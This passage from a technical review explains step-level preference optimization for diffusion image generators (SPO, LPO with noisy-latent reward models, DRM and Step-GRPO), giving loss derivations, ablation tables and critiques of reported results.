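Another scale, $\alpha_t$, multiplies the output of each attention and feed-forward layer. Training begins with $\gamma_t = 0$, $\beta_t = 0$ and $\alpha_t = 1$, which leave the encoder unchanged, so the new scorer initially gives the same scores as PickScore. It can then learn, for instance, to give texture little weight at step 700 and more at step 100.

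The loss is PickScore's softmax, with the same provision for ties. For a pair with a winner, it is the Bradley-Terry loss with the step number inside the scores:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(\hat{x}_0^w, t) - r(\hat{x}_0^l, t)\big)\right]$$

SPO averages the loss over generation steps as well as pairs. The reward gap estimates the log-odds that a person would prefer one finished image to the other, given only blurred predictions of both. Liang and colleagues released one scorer for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another for SDXL, presumably because the blurred predictions depend on the generator that makes them.

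### Comparing candidates from one parent

To train Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO takes a noisy state, the parent, and samples four candidates for the next state. They differ only in the random noise the sampler adds during that step. The scorer ranks them, and the best and worst become the winner and loser. The update makes the generator more likely to move from the parent to the winner and less likely to move to the loser, relative to a frozen reference model. SPO then picks one of the four candidates at random as the next parent and repeats.

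SDXL needed a change, because its candidates hardly differed after one step. There, each branch runs for about three steps before the comparison.

If two candidates came from separate trajectories, one might already have the cat in the wrong place, and the difference in their scores would mostly reflect earlier steps. Candidates with the same parent share those earlier steps, so any difference between them arose after they branched.

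Ren and colleagues make a related point about the gradient. Write one sampling step as $x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the mean that the generator predicts, $\sigma_t$ is the size of the added noise and $\varepsilon$ is the random draw. If the winner and loser have different parents, and the network's mean responds to weight changes in nearly the same way at both, the update pushes that mean in the direction

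$$(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l) + \big(\mu(x_t^l) - \mu(x_t^w)\big)$$

The first bracket points from the loser to the winner. The second points from the winner's predicted mean to the loser's, which Ren and colleagues see as a pull towards the dispreferred sample. When the winner and loser share a parent, their predicted means are equal, so the second bracket is zero.

Their description of the pull seems too strong, though. If the samples come from the current generator, substituting the sampling formula reduces the whole expression to $\sigma_t(\varepsilon^w - \varepsilon^l)$, because the second bracket removes the difference that existed before the step. The update therefore depends on the random draws whether or not the parents match. With a shared parent, those draws are the only reason one candidate scored higher, but with separate parents, the label may reflect a layout that formed ten steps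 earlier, in which case the update is based on draws that had little to do with the result. Separate parents therefore make the signal noisier but don't necessarily reverse it.

### Results and ablations

Liang and colleagues compared the methods on 500 validation prompts from Pick-a-Pic, using existing scorers as judges. They also removed or changed parts of SPO one at a time. These are results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

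| Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.53 | −0.16 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.98 | 0.11 |
| SPO | 21.43 | 0.17 |
| SPO with separate trajectories | 20.63 | −0.03 |
| SPO, next parent always the winner | 17.87 | −2.27 |
| SPO, next parent always the loser | 19.36 | −1.37 |
| SPO with the original PickScore as scorer | 20.28 | −0.30 |
| SPO with a noise-trained scorer, no step number | 21.19 | 0.14 |
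| SPO on steps up to 500 only | 20.69 | 0.08 |
| SPO on all steps up to 1000 | 19.77 | −0.45 |

PickScore is likely to favor SPO, since SPO's scorer is derived from it. But ImageReward ranks all ten rows in the same order, which makes the large differences more credible.

Removing the shared parent shrank the gain in PickScore over the untuned model from 0.90 to 0.10. Training the scorer on noised images matters about as much. Using the original PickScore on predicted clean images instead made the generator worse than the untuned model. The step number, which gives the method its name, added only 0.24 to PickScore, a small difference in these experiments. Raising the number of candidates from four to eight lowered PickScore by the same amount but raised ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.42.

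Always continuing from the winner ruined the generator. Liang and colleagues suspect that this biases training towards states that are already good. TailorPO also always continues from the winner, but it works, so the approach doesn't always fail.

TailorPO also shows that a step-wise method can work without a specially trained scorer. It samples two candidates from a shared parent, predicts the clean image for each, and scores the predictions with an existing reward model. On simple animal prompts, ranking the intermediate states in this way raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.79 to 6.40, and sharing the parent raised it further to 6.69. A variant that also nudges the preferred candidate along the reward model's gradient reached 6.78.

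TailorPO assumes that the predicted image's score is close to the average score of the possible final images. Ren and colleagues checked this by generating 100 final images from each noisy state. With 12 of the 20 steps remaining, the average error was about 5% for the aesthetic score and 23% for a compressibility score. They argue that small errors don't matter because training needs only the order of two candidates. But 5% of an aesthetic score near 5.8 is about 0.3, and candidates from the same parent may differ by less than that, though errors common to both would cancel. The check also leaves out the two noisiest of the five steps at which TailorPO trains.

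In the main comparison on animal prompts, TailorPO had a higher aesthetic score than SPO, 6.66 to 5.89. The comparison probably favours TailorPO, which was trained on the same scorers used to evaluate it, while SPO was run from its released code. SPO was slightly ahead on PickScore, 20.38 to 20.34. TailorPO improved PickScore by only 0.14 over the untuned model, which fits the earlier finding that an unmodified PickScore is unreliable for predicted images.

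In the SPO paper's SDXL experiments, SPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on all four automatic metrics. PickScore was 21.95 for the untuned model, 22.64 with Diffusion-DPO and 23.06 with SPO. Ten people also compared images for about 300 prompts, and they preferred SPO's images overall and found them more attractive.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports that models trained with SPO follow prompts less well than those trained with Diffusion-DPO on GenEval, which tests objects, colours and positions. SPO lowered the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.6 to 40.5, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 43.8. For SDXL, SPO gained about one point and Diffusion-DPO more than eight. The first version of the SPO paper claimed better alignment with complex prompts, but Liang and colleagues gave the CVPR 2025 version a narrower title that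 mentions only "aesthetic post-training".

### Why training stopped at step 750

SPO's scorer assumes that noised copies of a pair keep the original label, an assumption its developers had criticised in other methods. For example, a lightly noised copy of the cat-and-dog pair keeps a label based on layout, even though the visible details favour the other image. The assumption does less harm in a scorer, which learns from many pairs and can average out some of the mistakes. The candidates also share a parent, so late in generation their layouts are almost the same. The scorer's preference for good layouts then has little effect on their ranking, which depends mostly on the details.

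Early in generation, layouts can still diverge, but the predicted images are too blurred for the scorer to rank them reliably. Liang and colleagues therefore treated all candidates above step 750 as tied. Because generation runs from step 1000 down to 0, this cut-off removes feedback from the first quarter. Including those steps made the generator worse than the untuned model, as the table shows. Lowering the cut-off to step 500 lost most of SPO's gain, which came from the steps between 500 and 750.

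*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) attributes SPO's weakness at following prompts to a mismatch in the training data. The scorer is trained on finished images with noise added, but it has to judge states that the generator reaches by removing noise. According to the paper, this mismatch leads the scorer to favour texture, lighting and colour over layout. The cut-off is a simpler explanation, because SPO gives no feedback on the first quarter of generation and so can't do much about layout. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

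*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* showed that the missing steps are valuable. Training with a latent scorer on only steps 750 to 950 gave a PickScore of 21.54, close to the 21.69 from the full range.

Decoding adds computation. With 20 sampling steps and four candidates per step, about 60 candidates per image fall below the cut-off, and each needs a prediction from the generator, a pass through the decoder and a pass through the scorer. Even so, Liang and colleagues needed 234 GPU-hours for SDXL, including the scorer's training, compared with the figure of about 4,800 they give for Diffusion-DPO. They attribute the saving to more accurate labels, but SPO also trains on fresh samples from the generator, which may itself speed up learning. The latent method cut SPO's total training time by a further factor of 2.5 to 3.5.

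*A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Tee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) keeps SPO's basic design but finds that SPO gives too little weight to later steps and that its gradient estimates are noisy. The paper simplifies the loss and reduces the noise, and reports more attractive images that match their prompts more closely on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

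SPO needs randomness to produce several candidates from one parent, which limits its use with deterministic flow-matching samplers. Other methods have abandoned separate scorers for intermediate states. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025), which applies GRPO to flow-matching models, argues that step-wise scorers are notoriously hard to train because intermediate states are so ambiguous. Latent scorers work on latents directly, which addresses the blur and removes the computation needed to decode them into pixels. *DRM Diffusion based Reward Model With Step wise Guidance* (2026) uses a latent scorer to reward noisy latents at every step, including those SPO had to skip.

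## LRM: the Bradley-Terry loss on noisy latents

SPO has to turn every noisy state into an image before scoring it, because its scorer is derived from a network trained on images. A diffusion model is already trained to process noisy latents alongside a prompt, at every noise level. Zhang, Da and colleagues used this in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*. Their Latent Reward Model (LRM) is a copy of a generator's network with a scoring layer in place of its usual output, and they train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on noisy latents.

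### One training step

Each training example is a labelled pair from Pick-a-Pic. The generator's autoencoder encodes the winner and the loser into latents. The procedure draws one step number $t$ for the pair and adds noise of that strength to both latents, with a separate noise array for each. Both noisy latents then go through the diffusion network, along with the prompt and the step number. LRM takes features from inside the network, averages them over the positions in the image and projects them to a single vector $V$. The text encoder supplies a vector $T$ for the prompt $c$, and the score is their scaled cosine similarity:

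$$S(x_t, t, c) = \tau\,\frac{V \cdot T}{\lVert V\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}$$

The scale $\tau$ is learned, as in PickScore. It starts at about 14.3, so a difference of 0.07 in cosine similarity initially makes a reward gap of 1. The loss is the usual one, averaged over noise levels as well as pairs:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(S(x_t^w, t, c) - S(x_t^l, t, c)\big)\right]$$

One refinement borrows from classifier-free guidance, a standard trick in image generation. There, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them so that the image follows the prompt more closely. LRM does the same with its visual features:

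$$V_{\text{enh}} = V_{\text{no prompt}} + g\,\big(V_{\text{prompt}} - V_{\text{no prompt}}\big)$$

With $g = 1$ this is the ordinary feature. Larger values emphasise how the prompt changes the features the network extracts from the latent, and give less weight to what it would extract without the prompt, such as pleasant colours. Raising $g$ from 1 to 7.5 made LRM's scores correlate more with CLIP's measure of text match and less with an aesthetic scorer. A Stable Diffusion 1.5 generator trained with the scorer improved from 46.6 to 48.4 on GenEval, while its aesthetic score fell from 6.05 to 5.95.

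LRM adds separate noise to the two images in a pair. *Euphonium* (2026), a method for steering video generators, applies the same loss to noisy video latents but adds the same noise array to both members of a pair, as SPO does. The advantage of sharing the noise is that at pure noise the two latents are identical, so the reward gap and the gradient on the network's weights are both exactly zero, which leaves nothing to memorise. The drawback is that any part of the score that depends only on the noise cancels out of the gap, so the loss does nothing to discourage it. That could matter later, because candidates sampled from one parent differ in the noise they received.

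### What the gap estimates

The annotator compared two clean images, while LRM sees two noisy ones. What does a gap between its scores mean, then?

Take one noise level and one particular pair of noisy latents, $a_t$ and $b_t$. Let $q$ be the probability that a person prefers clean image A to clean image B, given only these two latents and the prompt. Among training pairs that look like this one, a share $q$ carry a label for A, so the expected loss is

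$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Its derivative with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, which is zero when

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best gap is therefore the log-odds of the clean preference given the noisy evidence. Many clean pairs could have produced the two latents, and $q$ averages over them:

$$q = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\Delta_0) \mid a_t, b_t\right]$$

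where $\Delta_0$ is the true gap between the clean images. The average runs over probabilities and not over gaps. Suppose the latents fit two clean pairs equally well, one with a gap of +3 and one with a gap of −1. The win probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, with an average of 0.61, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45. Averaging the gaps themselves would have given 1.

As noise removes information, the win probabilities move towards one half and the gaps shrink, until at pure noise every gap should be zero. A single pair can move the other way, because two images of equal quality may, once noised, resemble a pair with a clear winner. But more noise can never increase the overall spread of the best predictions across all pairs. A gap of 1 should be rarer at step 900 than at step 100, but at both steps it means a 73% chance that people would prefer the image behind the higher-scoring latent.

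LRM scores each latent separately, so it cannot choose a new gap for every pair. In the example, let B be a fixed image with a score of 0, and let A's clean score be either 3 or −1. The best gap between A and B is 0.45. If A is instead compared with a worse image whose score is −3, the possible gaps are 6 and 2, the average win probability is 0.94, and the best gap is about 2.7. But if A's score were 0.45, that gap would be 3.45. No single score for A gives the best gap in both comparisons, so the score the network learns has to be a compromise.

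*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing reward models for calibration as well as accuracy, that is, checking whether pairs with a predicted 70% win chance really go that way 70% of the time. Done separately at each noise level, such a test would show how close LRM comes to the ideal. Zhang and colleagues instead give pairwise accuracy near the clean end, on the validation and test sets of Pick-a-Pic:

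| Scorer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LRM from Stable Diffusion 1.5, step 0 | 65.5 |
| LRM from Stable Diffusion 1.5, step 200 | 67.2 |
| LRM from SDXL, step 0 | 67.4 |
| LRM from SDXL, step 200 | 69.3 |
| HPSv2 | 64.8 |
| PickScore | 71.9 |

Both LRMs did better with a little noise added, although noise can only destroy information about the image. The clean latent must therefore contain evidence that the network fails to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slight noise better activates the diffusion model's feature extraction. This seems plausible, since denoising a clean latent is trivial and requires little analysis of the image.

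### Filtering the labels

Averaging over clean pairs shows what a perfect scorer would do with inherited labels, but a real scorer has to learn from a limited number of them, and many can become misleading once noise is added. In over 70% of Pick-a-Pic pairs, the winner has a lower aesthetic score or a lower CLIP score than the loser. For example, a user may have picked an image for its fine detail even though it matched the prompt less well. If noise hides that detail, what remains visible favours the loser.

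The 70% figure overstates the problem, though, because much of the apparent conflict probably comes from the scorers. On Pick-a-Pic's validation and test sets, the aesthetic scorer matches human preferences only 54.0% of the time and the CLIP score 61.8%. If the two scorers' results were unrelated, the winning image would score higher on both in only about a third of pairs, even if every human label were correct.

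The remedy, Multi-Preference Consistent Filtering, keeps only pairs in which the winner also does well on three automatic scorers: the aesthetic scorer, the CLIP score and VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The strict version requires the winner to lead on all three. The medium and loose versions let it trail on aesthetics, by a little or by more, but still require it to lead on the two measures of text match. Here is how generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out after training with each scorer:

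| Filter on LRM's training pairs | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.66 | 21.49 |
| Strict | 45.77 | 21.61 |
| Medium | 48.39 | 21.69 |
| Loose | 48.62 | 21.47 |

The strict filter barely improved the GenEval score. Zhang and colleagues explain that a diffusion backbone, unlike CLIP, was never trained to compare images with text, and overfits to aesthetics if the preferred image is always the better-looking one. With the loose filter, differences in the scorer's ratings of paired images correlated negatively with differences in their aesthetic scores. The generator's aesthetic score was 5.75, compared with 5.95 for the medium filter, which became the default.

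Zhang and colleagues briefly acknowledge that the filtering may import the biases of the three scorers, but the problem is more serious than they suggest. After any of the three filters, the winner of every remaining pair has the higher CLIP score. A network could therefore predict every training label by learning only to reproduce CLIP's scores. Human choices still affect which pairs remain, because the filters remove any pair on which the annotator and CLIP disagree, but those are the pairs where human labels add the most information.

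After filtering, the score gap between two images also no longer estimates how divided people would be, as it did on the original data. The clean images now determine the label with certainty, so the loss keeps pushing their scores further apart, and any resulting overconfidence will not show up in training.

LRM agrees with people more often than any of the three filtering scorers does, so it did not become a copy of CLIP. A good combination of the three might agree with people as often, though. The gain on GenEval is also credible, because GenEval checks objects, counts and colours without using any of the filtering scorers. The aesthetic results deserve less trust, because the same scorer helped choose the data and judge the outcome. Without filtering, the LRM-trained generator had a lower aesthetic score than SPO's (5.77 against 5.93), but with the medium filter its score was marginally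 higher than SPO's.

Filtering may matter less with other data. When Zhang and colleagues trained LRM on the entire HPDv2 training set, the resulting generator scored 47.3 on GenEval, nearly as high as with filtered Pick-a-Pic data. Its ImageReward score was higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.66.

### Latent Preference Optimization

Latent Preference Optimization (LPO) trains a generator with LRM. At each of 20 sampling steps, the generator draws four candidates for the next state from a shared parent, as in SPO, and LRM scores these noisy latents directly. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates become the winner and loser if their normalised scores differ by more than a threshold.

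The threshold varies because the sampler does not add the same amount of noise at every step. Late in generation the random part, with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, is small. The candidates are then nearly identical, and a fixed threshold would throw away almost all of them. LPO therefore ties the threshold to $\sigma_t$:

$$h_t = h_{\min} + \frac{\sigma_t - \sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}}\,(h_{\max} - h_{\min})$$

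The threshold ranges from 0.35 to 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.45 to 0.6 for SDXL. This keeps many more pairs, especially at intermediate steps. The benefit over a well-chosen constant is modest. A fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered ImageReward from 0.66 to 0.61 and left GenEval unchanged.

A threshold on the score gap makes sense because a small gap is weak evidence that either candidate is better. Labeling one of them the winner would turn a nearly random choice into a firm preference. The threshold also protects against small scoring errors, but not against a scorer that gives the worse candidate a much higher score.

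The update to the generator is itself a pairwise loss. Write $p_\theta$ for the probability that the generator being trained assigns to a step and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability under the frozen reference model. For a parent $x_{t+1}$, LPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t^w \mid x_{t+1}, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w \mid x_{t+1}, c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x_t^l \mid x_{t+1}, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l \mid x_{t+1}, c)}\right]\right)$$

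Each sampling step is a draw from a Gaussian, so each log-ratio has a simple form:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)} = \frac{\lVert x_t - \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x_t - \mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The log-ratio of the two models' likelihoods for a candidate is positive when the trained generator's predicted mean $\mu_\theta$ is closer to the candidate than the reference model's mean is. The loss decreases when $\mu_\theta$ moves closer to the winner than to the loser. LRM's scores are used only to select candidates, so a pair that barely qualifies gets the same label as one with an obvious winner.

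The constant $\beta$ controls how far the generator moves from the reference. Values of 100 and 500 gave nearly the same results. The GenEval score was about 1.4 points lower at 20. Very large values kept the generator so close to its starting point that it learned little.

### Results against Diffusion-DPO and SPO

Zhang and colleagues ran the released versions of the earlier methods through their own evaluation code, on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts plus the GenEval prompts:

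| Generator | Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.56 | 0.01 | 5.47 | 42.6 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 0.30 | 5.60 | 43.8 |
| | SPO | 21.22 | 0.17 | 5.93 | 40.5 |
| | LPO | 21.69 | 0.66 | 5.95 | 48.4 |
| SDXL | None | 21.65 | 0.48 | 5.92 | 49.4 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 0.85 | 5.94 | 57.8 |
| | SPO | 22.70 | 1.00 | 6.34 | 50.5 |
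| | LPO | 22.86 | 1.22 | 6.36 | 59.3 |

LPO leads in every column, though only narrowly on SDXL, where it beats SPO by 0.02 on aesthetics and Diffusion-DPO by 1.5 points on GenEval. The SPO paper's PickScore for SDXL, 23.06, is higher than LPO's 22.86, but the untuned SDXL in that paper also scored higher. SPO's PickScore gain over the untuned model is 1.11 in its own paper and 1.05 here, while LPO's is 1.21.

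Half of the GenEval improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from prompts with two objects, where the success rate rose from 37% to 55%. Success on prompts that specify positions rose only from 3.8% to 7.0%.

Some of the advantage over SPO comes from the filtered data. But even without the filter, LPO beat SPO by 5.2 points on GenEval and 0.27 on PickScore, so the scorer and its wider range of steps account for much of the advantage. Five experts also rated images from 200 prompts for overall preference, looks and match to the prompt. LPO won on all three, although its lead on prompt matching was smaller than the automatic tests had suggested. On SDXL, LPO performed about as well as IterComp, which was trained on a private data set with images from newer generators.

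The savings in computation are easier to interpret. These are hours on A100 GPUs, with the scorer's training included:

| Generator | Diffusion-DPO | SPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 240 | 80 | 23 |
| SDXL | 2,560 | 234 | 92 |

For SDXL, LPO takes 52 hours to train the scorer and 40 to train the generator. Its 28-fold reduction in training time over Diffusion-DPO depends on the estimate used for that method, and the SPO paper's higher estimate of about 4,800 hours would make the reduction larger. LPO is faster than SPO because LRM skips the clean-image prediction and decoding that SPO needs for each candidate, and scores a latent in about 0.005 seconds. With four candidates, a sampling step takes a sixth as long as in SPO.

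### The value of the noisiest steps

SPO had to treat the first quarter of generation as a tie. For LPO, that quarter turned out to be the most useful. Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on different ranges of steps, where 950 is nearly pure noise:

| Steps used in training | Aesthetic | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 42.6 |
| 0 to 200 | 5.43 | 40.1 |
| 250 to 450 | 5.53 | 43.0 |
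| 500 to 700 | 5.74 | 44.4 |
| 750 to 950 | 5.85 | 48.3 |
| 0 to 700 | 5.77 | 44.9 |
| 0 to 950 | 5.95 | 48.4 |

Under Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the noise at steps 750 to 950 has roughly four to eleven times the weight of the image. A scorer can still judge layout there because the noise is independent across entries of the latent, while a layout extends over many entries. Averaging over a patch of a hundred entries cuts the noise tenfold and leaves a broad shape more or less intact. Averaging also removes fine texture, so the evidence left at high noise is mainly about composition, which is also what the generator is forming at those steps.

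The ablation does not fully separate the value of a step from the amount of training done there. Fewer candidate pairs pass the threshold at low noise, so the run on steps 0 to 200 also had fewer updates. Still, it ended below the untuned model on both measures, which a shortage of updates alone would not explain.

LRM relies heavily on the noise level it is given. When Zhang and colleagues set the step number to 0 for every latent, the trained generator's GenEval score fell to 32.2 and its ImageReward score to −0.50. Removing the step number did little damage in SPO, but the tests differ because SPO's comparison scorer was trained without a step number, while LRM was trained with one and then given incorrect values.

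These results suggest that SPO followed prompts poorly largely because of its timestep cut-off. Restricting LPO to steps up to 700 removed about 3.5 of the 5.8 points it had gained on GenEval. The restricted LPO still scored 4.5 points above SPO, so the cut-off can't be the only cause, and filtering probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. Another proposed explanation is that SPO's scorer learns to favour texture over layout because it trains on finished images with noise added. But LRM trains on the same kind of data, and LPO still improves composition.

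### Noised images and generated states

LRM's training inputs still differ from the states it scores in LPO. It trains on images that various generators made for Pick-a-Pic users, with noise added afterwards. In LPO, it scores states that one particular generator reaches while removing noise. The two distributions would match at each noise level if that generator were a perfect diffusion model and the clean images were its own. But the Pick-a-Pic images are not its own, guidance pushes the sampler away from the ideal path, and the generator keeps changing as LPO trains it.

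LRM estimates log-odds averaged over the clean images in its training data that fit a noisy latent. LPO would ideally use an average over the images that the current generator would make from that latent. For example, if a latent could become either a well-drawn hand or a mangled one, its value should rise once the generator has learned to draw hands, but LRM's score stays the same.

LRM is also trained on different pairs from those it ranks in LPO. The winner and loser in a training pair are separate images that may differ in layout, style and subject, while the latents in an LPO pair come from the same parent latent and differ only by the noise of a single step. Human labels exist only for the training pairs, and high accuracy on those does not guarantee that a scorer can rank the LPO pairs. The improvement in the generators is indirect evidence that LRM ranks LPO pairs correctly more often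 than not.

In *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Xian, He and colleagues (2026) raise another difficulty, which is that the ranking of two trajectories can depend on the step at which they are scored. They sample and score at several steps and look for inconsistencies, to try to avoid choosing the wrong trajectory. Their scorer uses the complete diffusion model and adds its denoising output to the preference score, to keep the score reliable on noisy latents. Some reversals would occur even with a perfect scorer, because the log-odds should change as more of the image becomes visible, and the trajectory ranked higher early on will sometimes end up ranked lower. A reversal counts as an error only if the evidence at the earlier step did not justify the ranking made then.

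### Moving LRM to other generators

A scorer that takes latents as input depends on the autoencoder that produced them. The LRM built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised GenEval from 48.6 to 56.0 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which shares its autoencoder, so a weaker model can supply the scorer for a stronger one. On SDXL, which has a different autoencoder, the same scorer lowered GenEval from 49.4 to 40.9 and PickScore from 21.65 to 20.82. The aesthetic score still rose slightly, from 5.92 to 5.95, so that metric alone would not have revealed the failure. Pixel-space scorers do not have this limitation, since every generator's output can be decoded into an image.

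The architecture is less of an obstacle. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use convolutional networks called U-Nets, but most newer generators use transformers and flow matching. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues took the visual features from the transformer's 18th layer. They also replaced the deterministic sampler with a random one, because LPO needs candidates that differ. PickScore rose from 21.74 to 22.29 and ImageReward from 0.95 to 1.13. GenEval improved by only 1.3 points, to 68.6, and its score for giving each object the right colour fell from 58.8 to 54.8. The scorer was trained on Pick-a-Pic images made by older and weaker generators, and Zhang and colleagues expect better data to bring larger gains.

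*Flash-DMD* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) reused LRM on a version of SDXL distilled to generate an image in four steps. It applied preference training only to the noisiest steps, where the candidates varied most. Compared with training on all steps, this took 4.8 GPU-hours instead of 7.3 and scored higher on ImageReward and PickScore, but lower on the CLIP score, HPSv2 and another preference model called MPS. The paper's conclusion that high-noise training is better therefore depends on the choice of metric.

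Chen and colleagues also describe images from the LPO-trained SDXL as oversmoothed, and suspect that the generator was exploiting its reward model. A few example images are weak evidence, especially in a comparison with their own method, but their scores are consistent with this suspicion. When they applied LPO alone to the distilled generator, PickScore rose slightly while HPSv2 fell from 0.296 to 0.288. LRM and PickScore were both trained on Pick-a-Pic, so a gain on PickScore without a gain on an outside scorer such as HPSv2 is an early sign of over-optimisation. When they kept the distillation loss during preference training, HPSv2 fell only to 0.293.

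LRM can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tried a step-wise form of GRPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which LRM scores four candidates at each step. Its aesthetic score of 6.09 was higher than LPO's, but it reached only 45.9 on GenEval and took 64 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for LPO.

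## DRM: a reward for every step of reinforcement learning

LRM's developers tried step-wise reinforcement learning only as a side experiment. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, made it the main purpose of its scorer, the Diffusion-based Reward Model. DRM applies LRM's loss to noisy latents, with a larger backbone and more data. GRPO normally applies a single final reward to every generation step, and DRM replaces it with a score for each step.

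### A generator retrained to judge

The backbone is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching transformer with 2.5 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues removed its last three layers to bring it close in size to the 2-billion-parameter version of HPSv3, and trained the rest. A small convolutional network takes the resulting features, arranged as a map of the image, and reduces them to one number.

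Training took one pass through 1.4 million pairs from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. The loss is plain Bradley-Terry on two latents noised to the same level, so the difference between their rewards again estimates the log-odds that one clean image is preferred to the other, given the noisy latents. Unlike LRM's developers, Zhang and colleagues don't describe filtering the labels.

They argue that CLIP-style image encoders learn what a picture contains and neglect how it looks, whereas a network that can produce a well-composed image must have learned something about composition. To test this, they trained the same architecture from random weights. These are accuracies in percent:

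| Scorer | Passes | Image size | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM, random weights | 1 | 256 | 52.4 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| DRM, random weights | 3 | 256 | 53.7 | 59.0 | 70.1 | 63.0 |
| DRM, pretrained | 1 | 256 | 62.9 | 72.1 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| DRM, pretrained | 1 | 512 | 64.1 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 74.0 |
| HPSv3, 2 billion | – | – | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
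| HPSv3, 7 billion | – | – | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

DRM's best result on HPDv3 is 74.0%, compared with 63.0% when starting from random weights, but the random-weight runs also used smaller images. With images of equal size, the pretrained network leads by about nine points, even though it had one pass and the one starting from random weights had three.

Random weights are a weak baseline, though, because the labels carry at most 1.4 million bits of information and the network has more than two billion weights to set. The ablation shows that pretraining matters, but not that learning to generate images is better preparation than learning to describe them. Comparison with the smaller HPSv3 is more relevant to that question, and DRM beats it on all four test sets. But the two scorers also differ in architecture and training recipe, and the larger HPSv3 beats DRM on three of the four. Zhang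 and colleagues attribute some of this deficit to DRM's harder task of scoring noisy latents as well as clean ones.

The untrained network scored 63.0% on HPDv3, surprisingly close to the 63.5% that a fine-tuned CLIP backbone reached. HPDv3 mixes old and new generators, so a network can probably get many pairs right just by recognising which generator made which image. On ImageReward's test set, the untrained network was barely better than chance.

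### How much preference survives the noise

Zhang and colleagues also measured DRM's accuracy on noised versions of the HPDv3 test pairs. It was 74.0% at step 0, 73.0% at step 500 and 65.1% at step 750, where the noise has three times the weight of the image.

DRM loses almost no accuracy over the first half of the noise scale. Even at step 750, it is about as accurate as PickScore is on the clean images, at 65.6%. Most of the information DRM uses to predict preference must therefore be in the image's broad structure. A better scorer might extract more, so these figures are a lower limit on the preference information in the noisy latents.

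Zhang and colleagues describe DRM as reliable throughout generation, but they give no accuracy above step 750, so their test doesn't cover the very noisy steps from which LPO gained most. The test pairs are also easier than the comparisons DRM makes in reinforcement learning, because they are separate images that often differ in layout and style.

### The credit-assignment problem

Flow-GRPO, the usual form of GRPO for flow-matching models, adds randomness to the sampler so that the images in a group differ. Each finished image then gets an advantage, which is its score relative to the rest of the group:

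$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes every step of an above-average trajectory more likely and every step of a below-average one less likely. Clipping limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the generator near its reference model.

Flow-GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage, so an early mistake also counts against good later steps, as in Diffusion-DPO. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit-assignment problem. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls Flow-GRPO's approach to it "egalitarian".

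*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) shows two trajectories for one prompt that end with nearly the same PickScore. One's estimated score dips early, while the other's drops sharply a little later. Flow-GRPO would treat the two almost identically and reinforce the bad steps along with the good ones.

This is true of single trajectories, but over many groups the updates from shared credit are still correct on average, apart from some distortion from the normalisation and clipping. A step that makes no difference appears about equally often in good and bad trajectories, so its updates cancel out. The drawback is noise, which means that training needs more samples.

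*TempFlow-GRPO* made a single generation step random, kept the rest deterministic, and measured how much the final PickScore varied. The variation was largest when the random step was one of the first few, and close to zero when it was one of steps 6 to 8. When a late step is credited with the final reward, the variation in that reward therefore comes almost entirely from randomness in earlier steps.

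### Step-GRPO

Step-GRPO compares alternatives at each step. From one state $x_{t+1}$, the sampler draws $k$ candidates for the next state, six by default. DRM scores all of them as noisy latents, and the scores are normalised within this small group:

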